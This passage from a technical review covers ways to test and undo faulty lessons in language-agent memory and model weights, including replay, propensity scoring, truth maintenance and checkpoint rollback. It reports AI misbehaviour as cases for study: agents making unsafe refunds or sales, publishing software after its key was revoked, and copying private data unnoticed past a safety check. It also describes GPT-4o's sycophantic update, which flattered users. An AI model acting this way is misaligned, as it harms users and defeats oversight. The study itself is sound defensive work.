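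Finding the decisive step in a failed run is harder. When the agent chooses again at one step, it also makes new choices at every later step. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem important because the agent happens to avoid a later mistake. Shah looks for the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which is the last point where a new choice could still have made the run succeed. In the refund example, that step is the decision to refund the order.

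Shah tested a simulated run that failed only if two steps both went wrong. The reported total effect of 0.91 implies that each step went wrong 30% of the time when the agent chose again. Choosing again from the first step onward would reduce the risk of failure from 100% to 9%, or by 91 points. Choosing again at the second step alone would reduce it to 30%, or by 70 points. The two effects add up to 161 points, although the risk can't fall by more than 100.

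The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, avoids this double counting. Let v be the probability of failure when certain steps stay as recorded and the agent chooses the others again:

v(neither) = 0.09, v(first only) = v(second only) = 0.30, v(both) = 1

The first step's share is its average contribution over both orders in which the steps can be fixed:

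φ₁ = ½(0.30 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.30) = 0.455

The second step gets the same share, and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah's system estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps, and almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step.

These results come from simulated runs with known answers, and the demonstrations use imitation tools. Shah says the system reports an action-match rate (how often the model repeats its recorded action during a replay) but gives no figure for it. There is therefore no published measure of how faithfully the system replays a real agent.

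Such tests can also require many runs. Testing one change at each of the kettle run's twenty commands, with ten repetitions, would take 200 continuations. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) describes a small model trained to predict which events are worth replaying. On kinds of runs absent from its training data, the model's top-five lists had a recall of 0.93 for the events that a full set of replays had ranked highest, compared with 0.73 for a simpler method. This makes the model useful for choosing which events to replay first, but it was trained on one kind of replay and would reproduce any errors in it.

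### Testing a fix on a recorded failure

When a lesson takes the form of code, a test can be cheaper, because the model's earlier replies can come from the record. Chronicle calls this cut-point replay. Chawla and Koul built six small examples in which a tool did something unsafe:

- It issued a refund equal to the order number.
- It sent an invoice payment in the wrong currency.
- It read a sum of money as a number of shares.
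- It sent an email to too many people.
- It paid the wrong account.
- It deleted a production file.

In the share example, the customer asked for a sale of about $1,000 and the tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chronicle took the model's original request from the record and ran it through a new version of the tool that limited the size of a sale, and the new version blocked it. Across all six examples, the test failed the unsafe code and passed both the corrected code and a harmless rewording. A test that took every result from the record failed all three versions, because the tool's code never ran.

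Chawla and Koul then introduced 192 small errors into the corrected tools. The tests caught 51. Another 110 had no effect on the recorded input, and the other 31 changed details, such as a status label, that the tests deliberately ignored. None of the errors the tests did not catch would have let the recorded unsafe action through. But the tests did miss one kind of change, to the exact threshold of a limit, because the recorded sale was far above it. A single episode tests a lesson only on that episode's input, so other cases are needed to find the right boundary for the rule.

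The examples are also small, and Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, the fixes and the tests together. This kind of replay would be less decisive for a lesson written in words. A rule in a prompt affects behaviour only through the model, so at least one model call would have to run live.

### How often do researchers run the counterfactual?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want counterfactual runs to become the standard of evidence. In their view, anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore a point in the run, change only that part of the history and let the agent continue. They would accept a method that estimates the effect without this experiment if someone had validated the method against cases where the experiment had been done.

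They describe four kinds of change, each of which suggests a test for a stored lesson. The first is to correct the error, which for the lamp rule means removing the words about the surface. The second is to keep the words but attribute them to a different source, such as the user. The third is to replace the lesson with harmless text of the same length, to check whether the extra text alone affects the agent. The fourth is to insert the error into a run that didn't have it.

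In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models saw identical false claims either as their own thoughts or as text from a user, tool or memory. The apparent source changed the rate at which they corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. A test that moves a lesson to a different part of the prompt might therefore measure the effect of the move rather than the effect of the lesson.

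A replay can measure the whole effect of a lesson only if it starts before the agent acted on the lesson. Suppose a false lesson led an agent to delete a file, and a developer removes the lesson from the history but starts the replay after the deletion. The agent will continue without the lesson but also without the file, a combination that might never occur naturally.

To see how common such tests are, Pakhomov and Nijkamp surveyed 41 papers on agent failures from their own reading list. Two language models classified the papers from short notes. The first model counted 22 papers that altered a run partway through and continued it, and the second counted 13. The first found one paper that restored a running environment and continued the same agent, and the second found three. These last two counts fell to zero and two after Pakhomov and Nijkamp allowed for a known inconsistency.

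These counts don't give a reliable rate for the field, because the sample wasn't systematic and neither model read the papers. The finding about fidelity is firmer because it concerns named methods. Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss several that do run counterfactuals, including Causal Agent Replay, and none reports how closely its restored runs match the originals.

### What replay cannot restore

A developer cannot restore some parts of an episode. A website may have changed, a product may have sold out, and a person asked the same question again will not have the same mood or knowledge. The record still contains the original page or reply, but it fits only the original request. For example, the record may show that the agent asked a customer which colour of kettle they wanted and the customer answered "blue". If the agent without the lesson asks about the customer's budget instead, the record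 contains no answer to that question.

Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how a replay should handle a request that isn't in the record. The replay could stop there, which limits the test to the part of the run before the new request. It could use a simulated website or customer, but then the result depends on the simulation. Or it could contact the live service, in which case any difference might come from the service and not the lesson.

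A test also shouldn't repeat actions with lasting effects, such as sending an email or placing an order. Shah doesn't cover tools with real side effects, while Chawla and Koul advise directing destructive tools to an isolated copy of the system. If no realistic copy exists, the evidence has to come from past episodes.

### What logs can show without a rerun

Comparing success rates in old logs is often misleading. Suppose an agent attempted 100 tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard, and chose between two actions on each. The table shows how many tasks it completed successfully.

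| Tasks | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All | 39 of 50 (78%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

Neither action does better than the other on easy tasks or on hard ones. A leads overall only because the agent used it mostly on easy tasks, so a lesson writer looking only at the last row would wrongly conclude that A works better.

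Comparing overall success rates can favor the worse option. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) cites kidney stone data in which surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive treatment in 83%. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% to 87%) and large ones (73% to 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive treatment mainly to patients with small stones, who were easier to treat. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

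Agent logs can be misread in a similar way. In a set of attacks on agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed, 84.9% of the successful ones reached the agent through the reply of an outside service. But such replies carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks, so the first figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design and is little evidence that these replies are especially dangerous.

A method called inverse propensity scoring can correct for this kind of imbalance. It comes from survey statistics, where Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, dealt with samples in which some members have a higher chance of selection than others. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, apply it to logged decisions, and Bottou and colleagues use it to estimate how many clicks a different advertising system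 would have received. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and the estimated value of a policy π is

V(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of episodes, xᵢ is the situation in episode i, aᵢ is the action the agent took and rᵢ is the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The denominator is the probability that the agent would choose aᵢ at the time of logging, and the numerator is the probability that the policy being tested would choose it. An action that was rare in the log but common under the new policy gets more weight.

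In the example, the agent chose A with probability 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones. The estimate for always choosing A weights each success with A by 1/0.8 = 1.25 on easy tasks and by 1/0.2 = 5 on hard ones. Successes with B get a weight of zero.

Always A: (36 × 1.25 + 3 × 5) / 100 = (45 + 15) / 100 = 60%

Always B: (9 × 5 + 12 × 1.25) / 100 = (45 + 15) / 100 = 60%

The method works because the logged probability cancels out. In a given situation, the agent takes action a with probability p, and the new policy would take it with probability π. Each time the agent takes a, the reward is multiplied by π/p, so on average the action contributes p × π/p = π times its expected reward, which is what it would contribute under the new policy.

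The method can also test a more specific lesson, such as using A on easy tasks and B on hard ones. The estimate is again 60%, but it is more certain because the agent was already behaving much like this. Its standard error is about 6 points, compared with 10 for always choosing A and 14 for always choosing B. Estimates are least certain for policies that differ most from past behaviour, and following a new lesson often means adopting such a policy.

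### What the log must contain

For this calculation, the log must record whatever the choice depended on, which in this example is whether the task was easy or hard. Without that, the agent seems to have chosen each action half the time, so every success counts twice. The estimate for A becomes 39 × 2 / 100 = 78%, the same as the misleading raw rate. Bottou and colleagues warn that splitting the data by known factors does not protect against an unknown one. If the agent had also noticed that some tasks had clearer instructions, and the log didn't record this, the corrected figures could still be wrong.

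The log must also contain the probability of each choice at the time the agent made it. This can sometimes be estimated later from how often the agent chose each action in similar situations, as in the example, but that requires many episodes. If the agent's behaviour changed halfway through the log, a single estimate for the whole period would be wrong.

The log must also keep failures. A failed episode adds nothing to the sum, because its reward is zero, but it counts towards n. If the system kept only the 60 successes, the formula would give 60/60 = 100% for both actions. Many methods for writing lessons use only successful runs, and a memory built that way can't support this test unless the failures are stored elsewhere.

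The agent must have had some chance of choosing every action that the new policy would choose. If it never used B on hard tasks, the log contains no evidence about how B performs on them, and no weighting can supply it. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately randomising choices while collecting the data. An agent that runs at temperature zero and always makes the same choice in the same situation produces a log that can't be used to compare alternatives.

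When the probabilities are only estimates, Dudík and colleagues suggest combining them with a model that predicts each action's reward. Their "doubly robust" method starts from the predicted reward and corrects it using the logged outcomes. The estimate is accurate if either the probabilities or the predictions are accurate, and small errors in both partly cancel out. For example, if the predictions were 10 points too high everywhere and the probabilities were off by 10%, the estimate would be off by about 1 point.

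### Why language agents are a hard case

A language agent makes many choices in an episode, and the correction multiplies their probabilities together. Suppose that in the twenty-command kettle run, the original agent gave each command a probability of 0.8 and the agent under test gives each one 0.9. The two behave almost alike, but the weight for the episode is (0.9/0.8)²⁰, or about 10.5. If the agent under test gave each command 0.7 instead, the weight would be about 0.07. With weights this uneven, a few episodes can determine almost the whole estimate.

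The problem is worse if each token counts as a choice. A text of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 10⁻²³. *OTROPE* (2026) identifies these tiny values and the unstable ratios between them as a central obstacle to evaluating language models from logs, and proposes a method that avoids them. Bottou and colleagues leave out episodes with very large weights and widen the confidence interval to account for them. With long episodes, this could exclude most of the relevant evidence.

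The probabilities may also be unavailable. Some providers don't reveal them, and as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a log can mix runs from different prompts, settings and versions of the agent. Even when token probabilities are recorded, they don't directly give the probability of an action, because an agent can phrase the same command or question in many ways.

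The method is more practical when each decision has only a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies it to a health coach by considering only the coach's choice of tool and writing style. The study estimated the probabilities from the logs and capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. It evaluated each turn separately, which avoids the long products but leaves out any effect that one turn has on the next. It made no claim about the effect on users over a whole conversation.

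For many lessons, rerunning the task gives better evidence than logs do. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that log-based methods assume nobody can run the new policy, but generating new text with a language model is usually cheap, and the expensive part is having people grade it. Anyone with a working simulator can test the lamp rule by running the vase task fifty times with the rule and fifty times without it. Logs are more valuable for purchases, conversations with customers and other events that can't be repeated.

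A memory system could make such logs much more informative by sometimes withholding a lesson at random. Suppose it withholds a lesson in 10% of the episodes where it would normally supply it, and records when it does so. Each episode can then be weighted using the known probability of that single choice, rather than a long product of the model's probabilities. Successful episodes with the lesson would count 1/0.9 times in estimating the value of always supplying it, and those without it would count 10 times in estimating the value of never supplying it.

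Testing a lesson by knowingly withholding it from some episodes would be unsuitable if the lesson prevents serious harm. The test also assumes that one episode doesn't affect another. An agent that keeps learning breaks this assumption, because new lessons derived from the original can still influence it in episodes where the system withholds the original. The test therefore works best while the rest of the memory is frozen.

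## How is a lesson reversed once other things rest on it?

To reverse a lesson, a system has to determine which of the things built on it still have enough support without it. Computer scientists worked out the logic in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 2026 several preprints applied it to agent memory. The logic works if the system has recorded every dependency, but if a record is missing, part of the error stays in use. Changing the memory also can't undo actions the system has already taken, such as sending an email or making a payment.

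### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting the lamp rule would not remove any plan, summary or later lesson that the agent had already built on it.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested how six existing memory systems respond when a source changes. They deleted the source, corrected it, or changed the interface of a tool it described, then let the systems update their memories as usual. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected summaries, cached results and procedures stayed available to the agent, and more than 92% of the agent's later actions used information that was no longer valid.

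### Truth maintenance

A truth maintenance system, such as the one Jon Doyle described in 1979, is a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it. Each reason, called a justification, is a group of beliefs that works like a support set, so the system drops a belief only when none of its justifications is still valid. Unlike a support set, a justification can also list beliefs that must be absent, so an agent could hold the lamp rule only as long as no run contradicts it.

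Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stores each belief with the sets of basic assumptions from which it follows. The program can then immediately identify which beliefs still hold if an assumption is dropped, and compare what would hold under different assumptions.

A small example shows how the calculation works. Suppose the agent that failed the vase task keeps learning, and its memory now contains these items:

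| Item | Justifications |
|---|---|
| V: log of the failed vase run | None needed |
| H: log of a run that succeeded with the hall lamp | None needed |
| R: the lamp rule with its false wording | Withdrawn |
| A: "The desk lamp is broken" | {R, V} or {C} |
| B: "Take objects to the hall lamp" | {A} or {H} |
| C: "The desk lamp is broken but the hall lamp works" | {A, H} |
| D: plan to take the next vase to the hall lamp | {B} |

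The agent concluded A because the lamp rule, if true, would mean that the failed run was the lamp's fault. It later read its own summary, C, and took it as further confirmation of A. After someone withdraws R, the system works out what to keep:

1. It starts with the items that need no justification, V and H.
2. It adds any item with a justification whose members are all in the kept set. B qualifies because of H.
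3. It repeats this step. D now qualifies because of B.
4. It stops when nothing more qualifies. A would need either R or C, and C would need A, so both stay out.

The system has to build upwards from the logs, because if it only removed items that had lost all their justifications, A and C would survive by supporting each other. The method can't undo every effect of the false rule. It keeps the plan to use the hall lamp because that plan is still justified, but an agent that had never held the rule might have used the desk lamp, which works.

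Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their agent memory as a truth maintenance system for sentences in ordinary language. Ordinary language makes truth maintenance harder because a program can't extract a sentence's justifications from its text, so either the agent's software has to log them or a language model has to write them down.

### Repairing a run that used a bad memory

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) describes dependency-guided rollback repair, a method for repairing an agent's memory and its answer together. The method starts after someone has identified the faulty memory.

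Suppose a travel assistant's memory contains a hotel budget of $400 that belongs to a different user. The assistant plans a search with that limit, runs it, recommends a hotel, and saves a note that the user prefers cheap hotels. The repair has five stages:

1. **Build a graph.** The system links each step and stored memory to whatever it used. The links come from identifiers that the agent's software logged, so no model has to guess them.
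2. **Trace the effects.** The system follows the links forward from the budget record to the plan, the search, its results, the recommendation and the note. It ignores steps that merely happened later, such as a look at the weather forecast.
3. **Check for other support.** The system keeps an affected step if at least one of its direct sources is unaffected. The user's messages don't count here, because they prompt a step without verifying it.
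4. **Plan the repair.** The system deletes the faulty memory, marks unsupported steps as invalid and may quarantine unsupported memories. It then selects the invalid steps that could affect the final answer.
5. **Replay those steps.** The system runs them again in their original order with the repaired memory, and always writes a new final answer.

The third stage is deliberately lenient. If the search plan also cited a correct record of the destination, the system would keep the whole plan, including the $400 limit. In the lamp example, it would keep the summary C because the log of the hall-lamp run supports half of it. Truth maintenance would remove C because C needs both A and H to justify it.

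The quarantine rule also misses errors. The system quarantines an unsupported memory only if it repeats a number, identifier, date or status word that appears in the faulty memory but in no sound one. The note about cheap hotels doesn't mention $400, so it could stay in use. Lessons drawn from the consequences of an error will often share no such detail with it. For example, "The desk lamp is broken" shares none with the lamp rule that led to it.

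Wang, Yu and colleagues tested rollback repair on 150 tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. They planted faults in the agent's memory and told every repair method which memories were faulty. Rollback repair led to a correct answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the strongest alternative, in which a language model judges what to repair. Rollback repair also used 41.8% fewer model calls.

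The researchers then gave the agent the last request again, starting afresh with the repaired memory. The failure returned in 26.6% of the cases that rollback repair had fixed, compared with 12.1% of those the model judge had fixed. Each method fixed a different number of cases, so counts are easier to compare than percentages.

| Method | Correct after repair | Still correct when asked again | Model calls per case |
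|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback repair | 128 of 150 | 94 | 5.7 |
| Language model judges what to repair | 116 | 102 | 9.8 |
| Rollback repair, replaying every step it can | 126 | 117 | 24.0 |
| Clear the whole memory | 61 | 49 | 4.0 |
| Delete all retrieved memories | 51 | 29 | 4.1 |

Rollback repair was better at correcting the immediate answer, but the model judge produced more lasting repairs. Replaying every possible step did best, but used about four times the resources of selective replay. Relapses were concentrated among stale memories, which remain after a failed update or deletion. For these, the failure came back in 78.1% of the cases rollback repair had fixed.

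A second test used 50 tasks adapted from another benchmark, most with several faulty memories. Rollback repair fixed 34 cases, of which 32 stayed fixed, compared with 27 and 26 for the next best method. Each result comes from a single run with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

The main experiment is weak evidence about removing later lessons. Of the 143 memories that the agent had derived from others, the system judged that 141 had independent support, and it quarantined none. The repairs therefore mostly deleted the planted faults and redid the steps that had produced them.

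### Withdraw, rebuild, republish

The MemoRepair system of Zhao and colleagues is designed for the derived items themselves. First it withdraws every item that depends on the changed source, so the agent can't use any of them during repairs. Then it tries to rebuild them from the remaining sources. It recalculates cached results, has summaries and procedures rewritten, and abandons items with too little left to work from. Finally it republishes each rebuilt item that passes a test suited to its type, provided that any affected items it relies on have also been repaired. A procedure that uses a summary therefore can't return before the summary does.

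Not every repair is worth its cost. MemoRepair gives each item i a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ, and sets xᵢ to 1 if it selects the item and 0 if it doesn't. It then maximises

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ, with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever item i needs item j

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. Zhao and colleagues use λ = 0.3. Suppose a summary has a value of 1 and costs 4 to repair, while a procedure that needs the summary has a value of 3 and costs 2. The summary by itself scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it isn't worth repairing. The procedure scores 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 but can't return without the summary. Together they score 2.2, so the system repairs both. A standard algorithm for cutting networks finds the best selection exactly, even when there are many items.

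MemoRepair reduced the share of affected items still available to the agent from 69.8–94.3% under the existing systems to 0%. Zhao and colleagues point out that this follows from the design, provided that the provenance is complete. The system withdraws every item that the recorded links reach. Removing all the affected items and repairing none would also give 0%. If a link is missing, the items beyond it stay available and the system cannot detect this.

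Getting useful items back is harder. On ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use online tools, MemoRepair republished 22% to 45% of the items it considered repairable. On MemoryArena, a test of long-term memory, it republished 5% to 33%. The lowest figure was for deletions, because most of the affected records needed the deleted source as an input. Attempting every possible repair recovered only slightly more items, and MemoRepair used 57% to 76% of the resources that approach required.

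Zhao and colleagues also report a task score, but they calculate it from how many of the items a task needs are missing or outdated, not by running tasks. It is therefore still unclear how much the republished items help an agent do its work.

### True when written, false later

Unlike the lamp rule, some conclusions are correct when the agent stores them but become wrong later because something else changes. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such cases.

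In one simulated history, an assistant checked a software library, the model it used, and the security key that signed the model. All three passed, and the assistant's memory recorded the results. In the 23rd session, the user mentioned in passing that the key had been revoked. In the 29th, the user asked the assistant to publish the library. The memory still listed the library as having passed, so the assistant published it without checking again.

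Every record had been true when the assistant stored it. The notice mentioned only the key, and the request mentioned only the library. A search for records about the library would not bring up the key, and nothing the assistant read connected them.

Wang, Wu and colleagues' system, Tether, adds a field to each stored result that lists the exact versions of the things the result rests on. The lesson writer fills it in when it records the check, while the relevant documents are usually still in view. Before showing a result to the agent, a program follows these links through the whole memory. If it finds a failure, it shows the result as unsettled, which signals that the agent has to check again. The stored result doesn't change, so it counts as a pass again if all its support is restored.

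The benchmark included 1,364 requests to publish something when the failure was in another object it depended on. With an ordinary memory of separate facts, the agent went ahead and published in 844 of these cases (62%), compared with 4 (0.3%) with Tether. Tether still made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Treating every stored result as unsettled after any failure was just as safe but required 32% more checks than Tether.

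Showing more of the memory also helped, but much less. When the lesson writer and the agent could both see the entire memory, the agent still published 25% of these objects, so having the relevant facts in the prompt does not mean that the model will connect them.

Tether relies on its lesson writer to notice the links. In a separate test, Wang, Wu and colleagues varied when the user described the dependencies. The table shows the results for objects whose failure originated elsewhere.

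| When the user described the dependencies | Links recorded | Failing objects published |
|---|---|---|
| In the session with the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

Missing links account for almost all of these failures. With a complete chain of links, the agent published 1 of 370 failing objects. With a link missing, it published 40 of 81. Long chains are especially vulnerable. If each link has a probability p of being lost, a chain of d links is broken with probability

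1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

At a loss rate of 10%, a chain of three links is broken 27% of the time.

With Tether, the agent published 22.1% of the failing objects, compared with 62.5% when it used the memory of separate facts in the same condition. With two existing memory systems, it published only 2 to 3%, because it rechecked more than nine in ten objects. Wang, Wu and colleagues advise verifying everything when the links may be incomplete and even one failure would be unacceptable.

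The system also has to record the failure itself. The researchers replayed 24 real security advisories about software written in Go. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, Tether prevented every unsafe publication of software that depended on the faulty version. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, the lesson writer often failed to mark the named version as unsafe. The agent then published about two thirds of the vulnerable versions, with or without Tether.

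### Leaving the withdrawal to the model

A simpler design would give the agent the dependencies and let it decide what to withdraw. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. In a typical case, one action needs a piece of evidence, a second can rely on either that evidence or an alternative, and a third is unrelated. If the evidence turns out to be invalid, the model should suspend only the first action. If the evidence is later repaired, the model should resume that action unless something else blocks it.

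Abouzahra ran three models on 350 synthetic scenarios with three prompts each, for a total of 3,150 runs. The models received a structured list of every dependency, along with each event as it happened, and didn't have to find the links or judge whether a source was trustworthy. They withdrew at most 6% of the actions that had newly lost their support, and one model withdrew none of 754 under the main prompt. Only one run matched the reference answers completely, though a single wrong decision or missed report was enough for a run to fail this test.

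These were small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models. Fine-tuning the smallest model on examples of the task improved its behaviour, and it then withdrew 63 to 86% of the actions it should have withdrawn. But a version trained on simpler examples also withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had another source of support. Both trained versions stopped reporting forged permissions, although the original model had caught most of them.

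Once the links exist, an ordinary program can follow them exactly, so there is little reason to give this calculation to a language model. Tether's program took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. The language model is needed earlier, to recognise what depends on what.

### Delete, quarantine, restore or rebuild

After tracing the effects of a bad lesson, a developer still has to choose what to do with the affected items. Each of the four main options involves a different loss.

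| Remedy | What goes out of use | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the lesson | Only the lesson | Its text, including anything sound in it and the evidence of what went wrong |
| Quarantine it and its dependants | Everything on the recorded links | The use of any sound parts until someone rebuilds them |
| Restore an earlier snapshot | Everything stored since the snapshot | All the sound lessons from the same period |
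| Rebuild the whole memory | Every existing lesson | Computing time, and sound lessons that the new build doesn't reproduce |

Deletion destroys information that can still be useful. *PACMI* gives the example of a user who moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The old address should no longer affect restaurant suggestions, but it is still the right answer to a question about where the user used to live. The PACMI system keeps the text of every memory and labels each memory as active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. It correctly answered all 100 questions about the past, while a system in which a language model rewrote old memories in place correctly answered 42.

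The same experiment gives weaker support for tracing indirect effects. PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions of all types when it traced them and 11 when it did not, a difference that Wang, Liu and colleagues report as just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Each test involved only six older memories, and the answering model was given five items at a time, which nearly always included the new fact itself. The researchers also supplied the dependency links by hand. Tracing may matter more in a large memory, as the Tether results suggest.

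Quarantine, unlike deletion, also lets the system compare new lessons with the withdrawn one and stop the error from returning. The error can return because the episodes that produced the bad lesson usually remain in the record, and the lesson writer may draw the same conclusion from them again. But the quarantined text still exists, which is a problem if a person has asked for its deletion.

The studies above did not test restoring a snapshot. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need dependency links. Someone only has to know when the error entered the memory, and restoring an earlier snapshot removes everything that came later, including effects that nobody recorded. The longer the error goes unnoticed, the more sound lessons are lost. If the lamp rule went wrong on Monday and someone noticed on Friday, restoring Sunday's snapshot would discard everything learned that week and bring back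 any other errors the system had corrected since Sunday.

A full rebuild doesn't need the links either, but it can bring the error back. The log of the failed vase run is still among the episodes, and a lesson writer could again conclude from it that the desk lamp is broken. To prevent this, the system needs its record of retrieved memories, which shows the runs that the bad lesson may have affected. A rebuild also changes lessons that were fine, as Choudhary's repeated builds showed.

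Replacing more than necessary can also do harm. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe three linked projects. One may have finished software, another may have an audit receipt, and the third can release the joint result only when both are ready. If the receipt is invalid, correcting that record alone gives the right plan. Resetting both projects also stops the faulty release, but if the software was already finished, the agent has to redo it.

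Lin and colleagues also saw this kind of loss in the memory of a real set of projects. A revision meant to help with research planning left out the status of a report in another project, and an agent that read the new memory treated that status as unknown. The memory still fitted within its size limit when the researchers restored the missing paragraph, so lack of space had not forced the omission.

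If the links are reliable, it makes sense to quarantine the affected items at once and rebuild only the valuable ones. Otherwise, restoring a snapshot may be safer, even though it discards more.

### Effects outside the memory

An agent's actions can also rest on a lesson. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that believes order 841 qualifies for a refund because a tool returned a wrong result. By the time someone corrects the belief, the agent may have written it into a customer profile and paid the refund.

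MemTX, a memory system, handles whatever rests on a mistake according to its type. It revokes beliefs, and quarantines summaries and profiles until they can be rebuilt from other sources. If an action can be reversed, such as a booking that allows cancellation, MemTX logs that someone must reverse it but doesn't do so itself. If the action is irreversible, it can only record that the effect has escaped its control.

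MemTX labels tools as reversible or not in advance, and the labels never change. But a reversible action can become irreversible. For example, a company may be able to cancel a refund on the day it issues it, but not after the money has arrived. Recording the time of the action and the deadline for cancelling it would help, but MemTX has no place to store either.

Since repair is so limited, MemTX also tries to stop mistakes before they leave the system. It blocks irreversible tools while certain beliefs are provisional, including any that the agent has written but not yet committed. The agent must first submit these beliefs to checks on their evidence, date, sources and conflicts with other records. In 24 simulated refund tasks, agents using MemTX made no harmful refunds with any of the five language models tested. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the five, the closest rival in the main test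 caused harm in a quarter of these tasks.

The papers on rollback repair, Tether, PACMI and MemTX are not independent of each other, because they share two authors, Mingkai Zheng and Taotao Cai. The teams also built most of the tests themselves.

Li and colleagues also checked about 5.5 million possible states of the MemTX program and found none in which a withdrawal missed a recorded dependant. The guarantee doesn't cover unrecorded dependencies. In one group of tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX can block such a summary if the agent names the private record as its source. GPT-5.5 copied the text without naming the record, so MemTX had no link to check. All five models failed every one of these tests, with MemTX and with the eight other methods.

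## What if the lesson has been trained into the model's weights?

A lesson trained into a model's weights is spread across many of them, so a developer can't delete it like a note. The developer can go back to an earlier copy of the model, retrain it without the episodes behind the lesson, or train it further to suppress the lesson. The first two options depend on what the developer saved during training. Suppression needs fewer records, but the behaviour can return.

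### Why nobody can subtract an episode

A model learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each weight should change to reduce the error on each example, and moves all the weights by the average:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (1/B) Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, zᵢ)

Here θ is all the weights, B is the number of examples in the batch, zᵢ is one example, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error on that example grows fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a batch contains the pencil run and thirty other episodes, a single step combines their effects, and each episode affects many of the same weights.

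Storing each episode's share of the step and subtracting it later would not work either. Suppose a model's only weight starts at 0 and each episode moves it halfway towards some target. A bad episode with a target of 4 moves the weight to 2. A good episode with a target of 2 then leaves it there. Subtracting the bad episode's step gives 0, but a model trained only on the good episode would have ended at 1. The good episode had no effect only because the bad one had already moved the weight to 2.

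*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) says unlearning is hard partly because each training step depends on all earlier ones, and partly because training is random. Training programs shuffle the examples and often run in parallel without a fixed order. The paper concludes that a developer can recover the model as it was before training on an example only from a saved copy.

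### What the training record must add

Such a copy is called a checkpoint. An episode record doesn't show which checkpoints came before and after the model learned from the episode, so training needs its own record. This one is illustrative:

```
Training run    Fine-tune 9, from checkpoint 8
Batch 412       pencil-014, book-007, mug-022, kettle-005, in that order
Settings        Step 412, seed 77120, learning rate 0.00001
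Reward          1 for success, from the simulator's goal test, version 2
Filters         Failed runs removed, duplicates removed (both lists stored)
Environment     Training code 3.1, one GPU of type G
Checkpoints     Before step 400 and before step 450, with optimizer state
Evaluations     Same household tests on both checkpoints
```

The filters matter because they may have removed evidence against a lesson. For example, a filter that keeps only successful runs would remove the vase failure from the training data. Evaluations at each checkpoint help show when a behaviour changed, if they test for that behaviour.

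The optimizer state is a set of running totals that many training programs use to set the next step. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, points out that two models with identical weights but different optimizer states will learn differently from then on. In his measurements of a model with 2.8 billion weights, the log of examples, seeds, learning rates and steps took up 4.1 megabytes and one checkpoint took up 11.1 gigabytes, so most of the storage goes to checkpoints.

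### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Returning to a checkpoint discards everything the model has learned since, just as restoring a snapshot of an agent's memory does. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o, then in use in ChatGPT, to an earlier checkpoint because an update had made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

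In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI announced that it had restored an earlier version of the model and blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published days later, explained that the withdrawn update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

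The tests before release had mostly looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and finished it on the Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. The rollback, which started on Monday, took only about 24 hours because the previous version still existed.

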